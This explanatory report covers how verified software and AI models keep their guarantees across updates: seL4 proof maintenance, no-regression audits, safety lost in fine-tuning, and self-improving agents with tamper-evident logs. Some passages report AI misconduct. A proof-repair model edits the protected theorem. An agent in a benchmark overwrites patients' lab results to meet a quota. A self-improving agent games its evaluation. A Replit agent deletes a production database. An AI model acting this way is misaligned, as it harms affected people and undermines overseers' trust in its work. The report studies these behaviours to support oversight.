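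seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers have not proved. On Arm processors, the kernel has about 340 lines of assembly code that the proof assumes to be correct, and the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. It also assumes that the hardware works, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes work on a new security property that would include protection against them.

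The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but faults have appeared in code that the proofs assume is correct. In July 2026, the seL4 project (2026) released version 16.0.0, which fixed a critical cache maintenance fault that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel. The fault was in every previous version, including verified configurations for 32-bit Arm. The theorem remained true because it assumed that cache maintenance worked, but a customer who took "verified" to mean "cannot crash" was mistaken. A record of the theorem is therefore incomplete without its assumptions. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the proofs, and the project thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the faults they fixed.

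### What happens when a developer edits the code

Under the rules in seL4's *Pull Requests*, nobody can merge a change to verified code until someone has updated the proof or shown that the change does not affect it. On 11 June 2024, a developer proposed change 1261, titled "Make write-only mapping message consistent". The procedure for such a change is as follows:

1. A server runs the C preprocessor, which combines the source files and settings into the text that the compiler reads. If this text is the same as before for the verified configurations, the existing proof still applies.
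2. If the text has changed, a reviewer can add the label "proof-test", which makes a server rerun the current proofs on the new code.
3. If the proofs still pass, the developers update a manifest, a file that records which version of the kernel the proofs are about.
4. If the proofs fail, someone repairs them and submits the repair together with the code.

Change 1261 appears in seL4's *Pull requests* list with the "proof-test" label, which is meant for changes that fail the first check. Judging by its title, the change only made a message consistent, but the old proof could not be assumed to cover it.

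Which proofs break depends on what the developer changed. The seL4 team proves separately that the C code matches an intermediate design and that the design matches the specification. A faster loop with the same results may break only the proof that connects the C code to the design. A new system call also changes the specification and can break proofs about invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every call. Isabelle rejects the proof steps that no longer follow, and a person has to find new ones. According to seL4's *Platform branches*, which covers proofs for particular boards, these repairs are usually very small. Most changes to boot code need no repair because the proofs do not cover boot code.

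With each release, the project publishes the source code, a manual and notes on what changed. For security faults, the notes name the affected versions and configurations. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2026) also deposited *seL4 15.0.0* in Zenodo, a public research archive. The proofs have their own citable releases. Anyone can download the kernel and the proofs and check the proofs again in Isabelle, which gives much better evidence than a signed statement that they passed.

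### What it costs to keep the proof

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original seL4 proof at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or roughly 20 lines of proof for every line of code.

The size of a code change doesn't reliably predict how much work it takes to update the proof. During the original project, the team added a system call that combined a few existing ones. Writing it took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. Another change gave programs single-use permissions to reply to a message. It affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke invariants that much of the proof relied on, and the team needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again.

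The largest new feature so far is MCS, which supports systems that run critical and less critical tasks on the same processor. The company Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof of MCS for RISC-V processors in 2026, after years of work. Work on the MCS proofs uncovered some of the bugs fixed in version 16.0.0. Developers also change code to make it easier to verify. For example, a June 2024 proposal would restructure one MCS function for this purpose.

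The seL4 developers sometimes work around a problem instead of correcting existing code. For example, the constant seL4_UserTop marks the top of the memory available to programs, but on some platforms it is the last usable address and on others the first unusable one. Correcting it would have broken existing programs and required proof updates, so in version 16.0.0 the developers added a second constant and advised against using the old one.

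### Which configurations have a proof

Build settings determine which parts of the source code go into the kernel, so one release of seL4 can produce many kernels. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements, up to the start of December 2026.

| Configuration | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, compiled program, system setup |
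| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm with MCS | Functional correctness proof in progress |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness, without the "fast path" for common operations |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also lists a proof of the compiled program for 64-bit RISC-V. No proof covers kernels that use several processor cores at once, or hardware-supported virtual machines on x86. Version 16.0.0 fixed a fault in the x86 virtual machine support that let an attacker run any code inside the kernel.

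A company that says its product "runs on seL4" may be using a kernel without a proof. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists five RISC-V platforms that could run seL4 and marks only one as verified in 2024.

### When the specification changes

Formal proofs, in the words of Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A developer can also change what is stated. Suppose specification S₁ requires a kernel to erase a block of memory before giving it to another program. To make the kernel faster, a developer removes the erasing step from the code and the requirement from the specification. The proof assistant now checks

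behaviours(C₂) ⊆ behaviours(S₂)

and the proof passes, although the kernel no longer does what its makers promised under S₁. A confidentiality proof would probably fail here, because the second program could read the first one's data. But if a configuration has only a functional correctness proof, like seL4 on x86, the proofs might give no warning.

Legitimate upgrades also change specified behaviour. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies between "domains", which are groups of programs that the kernel runs on a schedule. In March 2026, the seL4 project (2026) released version 15.0.0, which lets a system configure this schedule while it is running. The release notes announce the change, but an engineer who relied on a fixed schedule must now check which programs can alter it.

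Checking whether a guarantee has changed requires the history of the specifications as well as the code. In the example of the erased memory, the code's history would show that someone removed a loop, but only the old specification would show that erasing memory was part of the guarantee. seL4's developers keep the specifications and proofs together under version control. seL4's *Commit messages* asks contributors to write the history so that later readers can find out when and why the team changed something. About a decade of this history is public, and an earlier decade remains private.

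Summaries are a poor substitute for the original record of what was proved. A note on *The Proof* describes the page as an archive of the 2009 result, but the page's statement of the theorem includes the compiled program and security properties, which the team proved later. A reader could easily conclude that the developers had already guaranteed these in 2009.

A team can also prove that the new specification, S₂, preserves the guarantees of the old one, S₁. If S₁ allows every behaviour that S₂ allows, then code that satisfies S₂ also satisfies S₁. A new feature needs behaviour that S₁ did not allow, so the team would compare the two specifications only on requests that existed before the feature. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes this approach at Amazon, whose engineers spent four years building AuthV2, a new version of the program that decides whether to authorise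 requests to its cloud services. They proved that the new code satisfies its specification, relied on extensive testing to check that it behaves like the old program, and put it into use in early 2024. For a new feature, they can prove that the new specification is backward compatible with the old one, then prove that the new code satisfies it.

### Automatic proofs for Amazon's s2n

Amazon's s2n is a library for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) describes how the company Galois verified parts of it, beginning with a random number generator and HMAC, which lets the recipient of a message detect tampering. *Proving Amazon's s2n Correct* reports that the HMAC proof reduced 103 lines of code to three lines of specification.

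The tools find much of the proof automatically, so they can often verify edited code without human help. *Continuous formal verification of Amazon s2n* describes rerunning the proofs each time the code changes, with little or no work from the developers. Anyone with the required software can run the same proofs on their own copy of the code.

Dodds, Launchbury and Magill conclude in *Formal Methods at Scale* that incorrect code cannot enter production. This is too strong for the library as a whole, because Galois verified only selected parts. Proofs of these parts are also easier to maintain than proofs of a kernel. HMAC is a small function with a published standard, so its specification has little reason to change, and an outsider can compare its three lines with the standard. By contrast, seL4's developers decide for themselves what their kernel should do.

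### Proofs written and repaired by AI

In early 2026, general-purpose language models still struggled with seL4's proofs. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognised the project but misused one of its standard proof methods, and several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant did not help. The paper instead trains a model to suggest proof steps and uses fixed rules to repair errors in them. In *IsabeLLM* (2026), a language model writes the outline of a proof, and Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to fill in the steps that fail.

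By the autumn, AI systems were producing proofs on a far larger scale. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that Claude turned existing tests into formal specifications, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not fail under stated conditions. Another program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found bugs, it fixed them and proved the new code.

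seL4's developers also do that last step after a change, but the guarantee here is narrower. A library can avoid these failures and still return wrong answers, which a proof of functional correctness would rule out. These proofs also cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux.

People can't read 180 million lines, and a sound checker means they don't have to, but they still need to read the specifications, especially if the same model wrote them. *CAPRI* (2026) deals with a related danger in proof repair. A model that has to make a failing proof pass can edit the theorem or other text it was supposed to leave alone, and Isabelle will accept the result if it is logically valid. *CAPRI* therefore adds a "repair contract" that lists the protected text and the part of the proof the model may edit. A repair counts only if Isabelle accepts it and a separate program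 confirms that it follows the contract. The benchmark has only 12 tasks, none from seL4. A system that could rewrite itself after proving the change safe would need similar protection for its definition of "safe".

### Reusing proofs for neural networks

A proof about a neural network needs a precisely defined set of inputs and a property of the outputs. For example, a network that recognises a handwritten 7 should still recognise it if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. Retraining changes the weights, so someone has to prove the property again.

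*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) shows how to reuse part of the old proof when a network changes. Many networks consist of neurons that compute max(0, z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If a verifier cannot settle the property while allowing both possibilities for a neuron, it splits the problem into one case for each. Splitting on k neurons can produce 2^k cases, so the choice of neurons matters. Suppose the proof for version 1 split on neurons 3, 5 and 8, and the split on 5 helped little. For version 2, the verifier can start with the four cases for neurons 3 and 8 and split further only where necessary. It checks every case with the new weights, so the result is a full proof for version 2, and the old proof only shortens the search.

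This made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers with up to several thousand neurons, and 3.8 times faster for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Both versions must have the same architecture, so the method cannot help when a maker replaces a model with a larger one.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions other methods that analyse the difference between two closely related networks. Suppose version 1 always scores the correct label at least m higher than any other label, and no score differs by more than δ between the versions. The correct label's lead in version 2 is then at least m − 2δ, so it still scores highest if m > 2δ. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps the network fixed and reuses work when the property or the inputs change, so it would help a maker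 who revises a guarantee but not one who retrains the model.

Language models have billions of weights, and nobody has a formal definition of "recommends a dose" that covers every way of phrasing it. The pharmacy company would have to test the upgraded model to check whether its guarantee still holds.

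## Certifying that a model update is no worse than the last

The pharmacy company can measure whether version 2 does worse than version 1 on the requests customers send, even though it can't prove that version 2 refuses every dose request. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to make this comparison with few human-checked answers and a known chance of error.

Let f be the old model and g the new one. Each input X has a correct label Y, which a person has to supply. The difference between the two error rates is

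Δ = P(g(X) ≠ Y) − P(f(X) ≠ Y).

The company chooses a tolerance ε, such as one percentage point, and an error probability α, such as 5 percent. It then tests whether Δ, the new model's error rate minus the old one's, is below ε, with confidence 1 − α. The audit can end in a no-regression certificate, which supports the claim that Δ < ε, or a regression alarm, which supports the claim that Δ > 0. If the new model is worse by less than ε, both claims are true and the company may get either verdict, so a model can receive a no-regression certificate even if it is slightly worse than the old one.

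### Why only disagreements need labels

For a single input, let D be 1 if only the new model is wrong, −1 if only the old model is wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the models give the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so D is 0 whatever the label. This means that

Δ = P(old right, new wrong) − P(old wrong, new right).

Labelling an input on which the models agree gives no information about Δ. The company can find the disagreements by running both models on the same inputs. If the models disagree on a share ρ of inputs, Δ cannot be larger than ρ. So if the company can show that ρ is below ε, it can issue the certificate without labelling anything.

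This works for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Two chat models rarely write the same text, so they would disagree on almost every request. The company would first have to sort answers into categories, such as "recommended a dose" and "did not", and the certificate would be only as reliable as the sorting. Balachandran's guarantees do not cover open-ended answers scored by a judge.

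### When the audit can stop

During the audit, both models process the incoming requests. The company sends each disagreement to a human labeller with probability q. A labelled disagreement counts as D/q and every other request counts as 0, so the average of these values is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

The company will want to check the results often and stop once they are clear. An ordinary 95 percent interval is unreliable when used this way, because each extra check adds another chance of error. Balachandran uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value, however often someone checks.

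*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a related test of whether a change improves an AI agent, and explains the principle as a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, each time the two versions disagree, stakes half of their current wealth on the new version being right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better than the old one, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5 percent, the gambler needs a wealth of 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6) or a longer run that includes losses. Balachandran's software in effect places such a bet against every possible value of Δ. It discards a value once the bet against it has won enough, and the remaining values form the interval.

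The audit stops as soon as one of these happens:

- The upper end of the interval for ρ falls below ε. The company gets a certificate based on unlabelled inputs alone.
- The upper end of the interval for Δ falls below ε. The company gets a certificate.
- The lower end of the interval for Δ rises above 0. The company gets an alarm.

If the inputs run out first, the company reaches no verdict. It splits α between the two intervals, so the chance of any false verdict is at most α.

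The company can use another AI model to choose which disagreements to label. Poor choices waste labels but do not invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection. But the choice must not depend on the correct label, so the guarantee no longer holds if staff label the cases that customers complained about.

### How many labels the audit needs

Suppose the new model is worse by exactly ε, and one of the two models is right on every disagreement. The whole loss comes from the disagreements, so the new model must be the wrong one in a share (1 + ε/ρ)/2 of them. Distinguishing a coin with this bias from a fair coin takes on the order of ρ²/ε² tosses. Balachandran proves that, when ρ is at least 2ε, there are cases in which any valid method needs an average of at least

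(ρ² / 4ε²) × ln(1 / 2.4α)

labels. The number of labels that Balachandran's method needs grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Someone who labels random inputs without comparing the models first needs about 1/ρ times as many, because only a share ρ of those labels is informative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company runs both versions on 10,000 inputs and they disagree on 4 percent. It then has to label at most 400 inputs instead of 10,000. Suppose only the new model is right on 210 of these, and only the old model is right on the other 190. The estimate of Δ is (190 − 210)/10,000, or −0.2 percentage points, so the new model looks slightly better. In a conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance, the standard error would be √400/10,000, or 0.2 points. The 95 percent interval would run from about −0.6 to +0.2 points, well below a tolerance of one point.

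The sequential audit needs more evidence because it lets the company stop at any time. In Balachandran's experiments with a one-point tolerance, the number of labels was close to 20,000 × ρ, which would be 800 here. The company would need at least 20,000 inputs to find 800 disagreements, so an audit of 10,000 could end without a verdict. The formula for the minimum gives fewer than nine labels, so it is a poor guide to the number actually needed. The number of labels in these experiments also grew in proportion to ρ rather than ρ². Balachandran acknowledges that the method is optimal only in its rate of growth.

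### Tests on 785 updates

Balachandran tested the method by replaying audits on data with known labels. Of the 785 updates, 715 changed classifiers for text, documents or images, for example by retraining them, quantising them or training them on deliberately corrupted labels. In the other 70, language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were fine-tuned to classify text. The table gives the main results for the 715 classifier updates, with a tolerance of one point.

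| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Audits in which the interval for Δ ever excluded the true value | 1 of 4,290 |
| Losses of at least two points flagged within 5,000 inputs | 651 of 660 |
| False alarms for updates that were no worse | 0 of 2,406 |
| Audits of acceptable updates that ended without any labels | 56% of 1,672 |
| Median labels for acceptable updates with more than 1% disagreement | 327, against 2,906 for labelling every input |

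For the language models, the method flagged about 92 percent of losses of at least two points. The interval missed the true value in about 2 percent of audits, within the 5 percent allowed.

An engineer could not have predicted the harm by knowing only the type of change. Quantising the weights to 8 or 4 bits barely reduced accuracy, but halving the rank of the weights, another kind of compression, reduced it by a median of 14 points.

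The share of audits that needed no labels depends heavily on which updates Balachandran chose. For every type of harmless update, the old and new classifiers typically disagreed on at most about 0.3 percent of inputs. The fine-tuned language models disagreed on up to 31 percent. A company that replaces its model with a new generation will probably need labels.

### What each audit leaves on record

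Each audit produces an evidence record with the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals, the verdict and the stopping time. It also lists how many labels the audit used, how the company chose the inputs to label, and any results for subgroups. With the logged value for each input, a third party can recompute the verdict:

1. Take the values in order. Each is 0 for an agreement or an unlabelled disagreement, and D/q for a labelled one.
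2. Recompute both intervals after every input, using the declared error probability.
3. Check that an interval first crossed its threshold at the declared stopping time, and that this crossing supports the verdict.

Anyone can repeat this calculation without trusting the company's arithmetic, but they still have to trust the labels and the choice of inputs. Balachandran's list of fields does not include hashes of the two models, so a company would have to add those hashes to tie the record to exact versions. As with attested safety tests, the company would also have to log each audit in advance to rule out selective publication.

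Balachandran promises to release a record-checking script when the paper is published. Balachandran cites the EU AI Act's logging and monitoring duties for high-risk systems as a motivation but does not claim that the records satisfy them.

### One error budget for a chain of updates

If a company runs ten independent audits, one per update, and allows a 5 percent chance of error in each, the chance of at least one false verdict could be as high as 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). Balachandran instead divides one error budget, α, among all the audits. If audit k has error probability α_k, the chance of any false verdict is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, so the company only has to keep this sum within α.

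For a known number of updates, it can divide the budget equally, which gives 0.5 percent to each of ten audits. For an open-ended series, it can make the shares proportional to 1/k². These add up to π²/6, so the schedule is

α_k = 6α / (π²k²).

With α at 5 percent, α_k is 3.04 percent for the first audit, 0.76 percent for the second and 0.03 percent for the tenth. Later audits need more labels, but the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α_k, so the tenth audit needs a little over twice as many as the first, other things being equal. The company can decide on each update after seeing the earlier results, provided it runs each audit on fresh inputs.

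In ZayxShawn's experiments, small language models repeatedly revised their own instructions. Without any such control, they kept every change that raised their score on the same 40 maths problems, and between 30 and 42 percent of these changes brought no improvement on fresh problems. With the betting test, the models accepted one real improvement per run and no false ones. However, ZayxShawn's guarantee limits the chance of error for each proposed change, not for the whole run.

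### How small permitted losses add up

An error budget limits false certificates, but the small losses permitted by true certificates can still add up. Suppose a model starts at 95 percent accuracy and the company allows each update to lose up to half a percentage point. After ten updates, accuracy can be close to 90 percent even if all ten certificates are true.

Researchers who compare drugs call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Balachandran claims that the error schedule rules it out "in the family-wise sense", but this is true only for updates that lose at least the tolerance. The schedule does not prevent smaller losses, which can add up to nearly the sum of the tolerances.

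The company could divide the tolerance as well, allowing 0.05 points per update so that ten updates lose less than half a point in total. But if the number of labels needed grows with 1/ε², a tolerance ten times smaller needs 100 times as many. Keeping the original model and comparing every new version with it may require fewer labels.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several choices of comparison in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured a disease-detecting classifier by sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A new version passed if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

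In one simulation, each new version of a classifier lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. After every two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower. A policy of comparing each version with the last approved one allowed this to continue until the classifier was much worse than the original on both measures.

Comparing each new version with the first approved version limits the total loss, but it lets the maker give up later gains. In another simulation, the new versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The policy that used the first version as its baseline approved many of the worse versions because they were still acceptable compared with the original. It did worse than the policy that used the last approved version. Feng and colleagues controlled both problems by requiring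 each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.1 Instant show that an update can look better or worse depending on the baseline. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the model with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant, dated 15 August and 3 October. One test uses deliberately difficult conversations to check whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*, the score rose from 0.688 in August to 0.986 in October, then fell to 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant. On this test, the new model was therefore worse than the version it replaced but much better than the one from three months earlier, so either comparison alone would be misleading.

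Keeping only the first and latest results can also hide a regression between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measures the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest versions than in the first, but it had widened in the versions between. The later improvement would not have protected customers who used those versions.

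### What an average can hide

In the example with 10,000 inputs, the new model looked slightly better overall, but it got 190 inputs wrong that the old model had got right, so the customers who sent those inputs got worse results after the upgrade.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies this problem in models that judge the relevance of search results. Newer versions misjudged some cases that older ones had judged correctly, even when the overall score improved. For an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8 percent with a simple prompt and 11.5 percent with a detailed scoring rubric. A company that runs Balachandran's audit already labels a sample of disagreements, so it could estimate the share of cases that the update broke and publish it alongside the average.

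It could also run a separate test for each language or region. Balachandran divides the error budget among these subgroups, so that the chance of any wrong verdict stays within the total budget. In experiments with eight subgroups, the method found 89 percent of the losses that Balachandran had introduced. But someone has to name the subgroups in advance. If nobody lists Portuguese, the average could hide a loss among Portuguese speakers.

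A certificate covers the mix of requests during the audit, but that mix can also change. Customers may ask different questions in flu season, for example. When Balachandran simulated sudden shifts in the inputs, the intervals missed the moving average in 15.9 percent of audits instead of the intended 5 percent. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced this to 6.5 percent. The company still has to repeat the audit if its customers' questions change after the release.

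Rare but serious failures are harder to catch. Suppose version 1 never recommends a dose, version 2 does so in 0.6 percent of dose requests, and they otherwise behave the same. The disagreement rate is below a one-percentage-point tolerance, so version 2 can get a certificate without anyone reading the answers.

The company could audit dose requests separately with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points. In a conventional test, if both versions refuse all of 3,000 randomly chosen dose requests, the company can be 95 percent confident that they differ on less than 0.1 percent of such requests (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The sequential audit would need more requests than this.

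### Safety lost through fine-tuning and upgrades

An audit that measures only accuracy on a new task can certify a model that has become much less safe. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that, as fine-tuning continues, accuracy on the new task generally keeps rising while attacks on the model succeed more often. When the training data was harmful, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5 percent to nearly 100 percent within 20 passes through the data. Training on maths and code had a similar but milder effect.

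Other studies confirm that harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems made two models substantially less safe, though harmful data did more damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. Fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions raised the overall success rate of attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 percent. The increase ranged from 3.2 percentage points on one set of attacks to 13 on another, so a company that ran only one of these tests could have badly misjudged the loss of safety. *SafeTune* (2026) recommends using several safety benchmarks for this reason.

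New generations of commercial models can also be less safe than the ones they replace. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents targets that were hard to reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 met the criteria. One model overwrote the lab results of 25 other patients so they would qualify.

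Li and colleagues compared older and newer models from nine product families, including models from 2026, on the same 40 scenarios. The share of runs with serious violations rose from 40 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. It also rose in two other families and fell in five, but those seven changes could be due to chance. The scenarios were artificial and AI models did the scoring, so the results are better evidence of changes between versions than of how often agents misbehave in real use.

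Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had human raters judge models' answers to a fixed set of 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, while newer Pixtral and Qwen models did somewhat better than their predecessors. The size of the changes is uncertain because the listed rates imply a rise of about 20 points for the GPT models, but the paper's summary puts it at 8 percent. The raters also changed between the two rounds. All three researchers work for Appen, a company that sells data services to AI developers.

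*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones generally committed fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The Claude and GPT families improved consistently on this test, but Ford and colleagues found that both had become worse. A general trend towards safer models is therefore weak evidence that a particular upgrade preserved a particular guarantee.

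Developers already run some tests to look for regressions. OpenAI used its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly for this purpose, and wrote that it would investigate if it saw "more substantial deterioration" in the categories most relevant to safety. To issue a no-regression certificate, OpenAI would have to state before the test how much deterioration it would accept.

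## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep every earlier version

In the cases so far, people decided when a new version was ready. Some AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, now write and test their own next version. When an agent produces dozens of versions in two weeks, people don't have time to write a statement about each one, so software has to keep most of the record.

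### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest rule for such a system is more than twenty years old. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may replace any part of its own code, but only after proving that the replacement is useful. Its initial code includes axioms about the hardware, the environment and the program itself. It also includes a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. One part of the program searches for possible rewrites and for proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only if it has proved that

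u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t)

Keeping the current code means continuing the search, so the right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber also gives a weaker rule, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may make any change it can prove does no harm. This rule resembles a no-regression certificate with zero tolerance, based on a proof instead of a sample.

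Like seL4's proofs, this one covers only what someone wrote down, in this case u. The design also keeps no history. A rewrite can overwrite almost everything in memory, and the machine clears its stored proof before each new attempt, so a later reader might find neither the old code nor the reason for replacing it.

Such proofs have not been practical. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot adopt some real improvements because it cannot prove them. Limited time and memory rule out many more. For AI agents, a proof would also need axioms describing how a language model will respond to a new tool, and nobody can write these down as exactly as seL4's developers can specify what their kernel should do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool that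 works well in one setup and confuses the agent in another. They therefore replaced the proof with tests.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new version

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a Python program and a language model that never changes. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has five steps:

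1. Software outside the agents picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solved over 40 percent and ranked among the archive's top two got 140 further tasks.
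5. If the child compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the software discards it.

A child can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Zhang and colleagues allow this because a worse agent may lead to a better one. Two ancestors of their best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder, and the final results were worse.

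After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source software projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent had scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but picking the best of many agents on so few tasks favours lucky ones, so 30.7 percent is the better estimate. These results are from 2025, with models of that time, and are a poor guide to what coding agents can do in 2026.

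### What the archive preserves

The archive stores each agent's code changes, parent and test scores. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish the prompts, settings and full logs. Anyone with a copy of the archive can follow the best agent's ancestry back to the first agent and restore any version along the way. When the researchers found an agent gaming its evaluation, they could trace the change responsible through the recorded lineage.

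An agent's behaviour depends on both its code and the model it uses. When the researchers ran the best SWE-bench agent's code with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, but with OpenAI's o3-mini it solved 33 percent. The record of a version therefore has to name the model as well as the code. Once the provider retires that model, nobody outside the provider can run the archived agent as the researchers tested it.

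Nothing guarantees that an agent in the archive keeps its parent's properties. To enter the archive, an agent only has to pass a check that it can still edit code. If the first agent always asks before deleting a file, a descendant could lose this habit without any change in its programming score. Someone who noticed could test each ancestor to find the version that lost it, because the system keeps the old code.

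Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety properties to the criteria by which the system evaluates agents. Asking before deleting could then become a condition of entry to the archive, which would hold each version's result on that test. But selection would also favour agents that pass the test but don't ask before deleting in other situations.

### Later self-improving agents

Later systems changed how the search works and when an agent may modify itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task. Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses "monkey patching" to change a program's code in memory while it runs.

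These last two methods make versions harder to identify. The version that finishes a task may not be the one that started it, and a hash of the files on disk may not match the code in memory. A recorder would have to store every change as it happens, along with the actions before and after it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not modify the software that chose parents and maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and the 2026 system Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable. If that procedure also writes the record, an edit meant to save time could accidentally end the record-keeping.

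### A lineage of versions and a log of actions

In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use the incident to show that investigators need to know which command the agent ran, whether a safety rule checked it, and whether a person approved it. A lineage records how an agent's code came about and how the agent scored in tests, but not what the agent did on a given occasion.

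A log of actions can show that the agent deleted the database at 14:05, but not why this version behaves differently from the one before. Investigators can match a log entry to the saved version of the code if each entry contains the hash of the code that was running. Agent Flight Recorder includes this hash, along with hashes of the agent's tools.

Agent Flight Recorder is one of several research prototypes of tamper-evident agent logs from 2026. It intercepts each tool call and records what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It links the entries in a hash chain, combines every 100 of them into a Merkle root M(t), and computes

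R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

The software then posts R(t), which is 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain. The entries themselves stay private.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the Merkle roots exposed those too. Only the blockchain copy exposed a split view.

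Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log. At assumed prices, posting the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An agent that performs one action per second would fill a batch in 100 seconds, and an intruder who took over the machine could rewrite any events recorded since the last posted root.

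Most of the test data was synthetic. The only real data was 38 events from five coding-agent runs, which the researchers used to measure speed and storage, not to investigate an incident. They acknowledge that an action that bypassed the recorder would not appear in the log.

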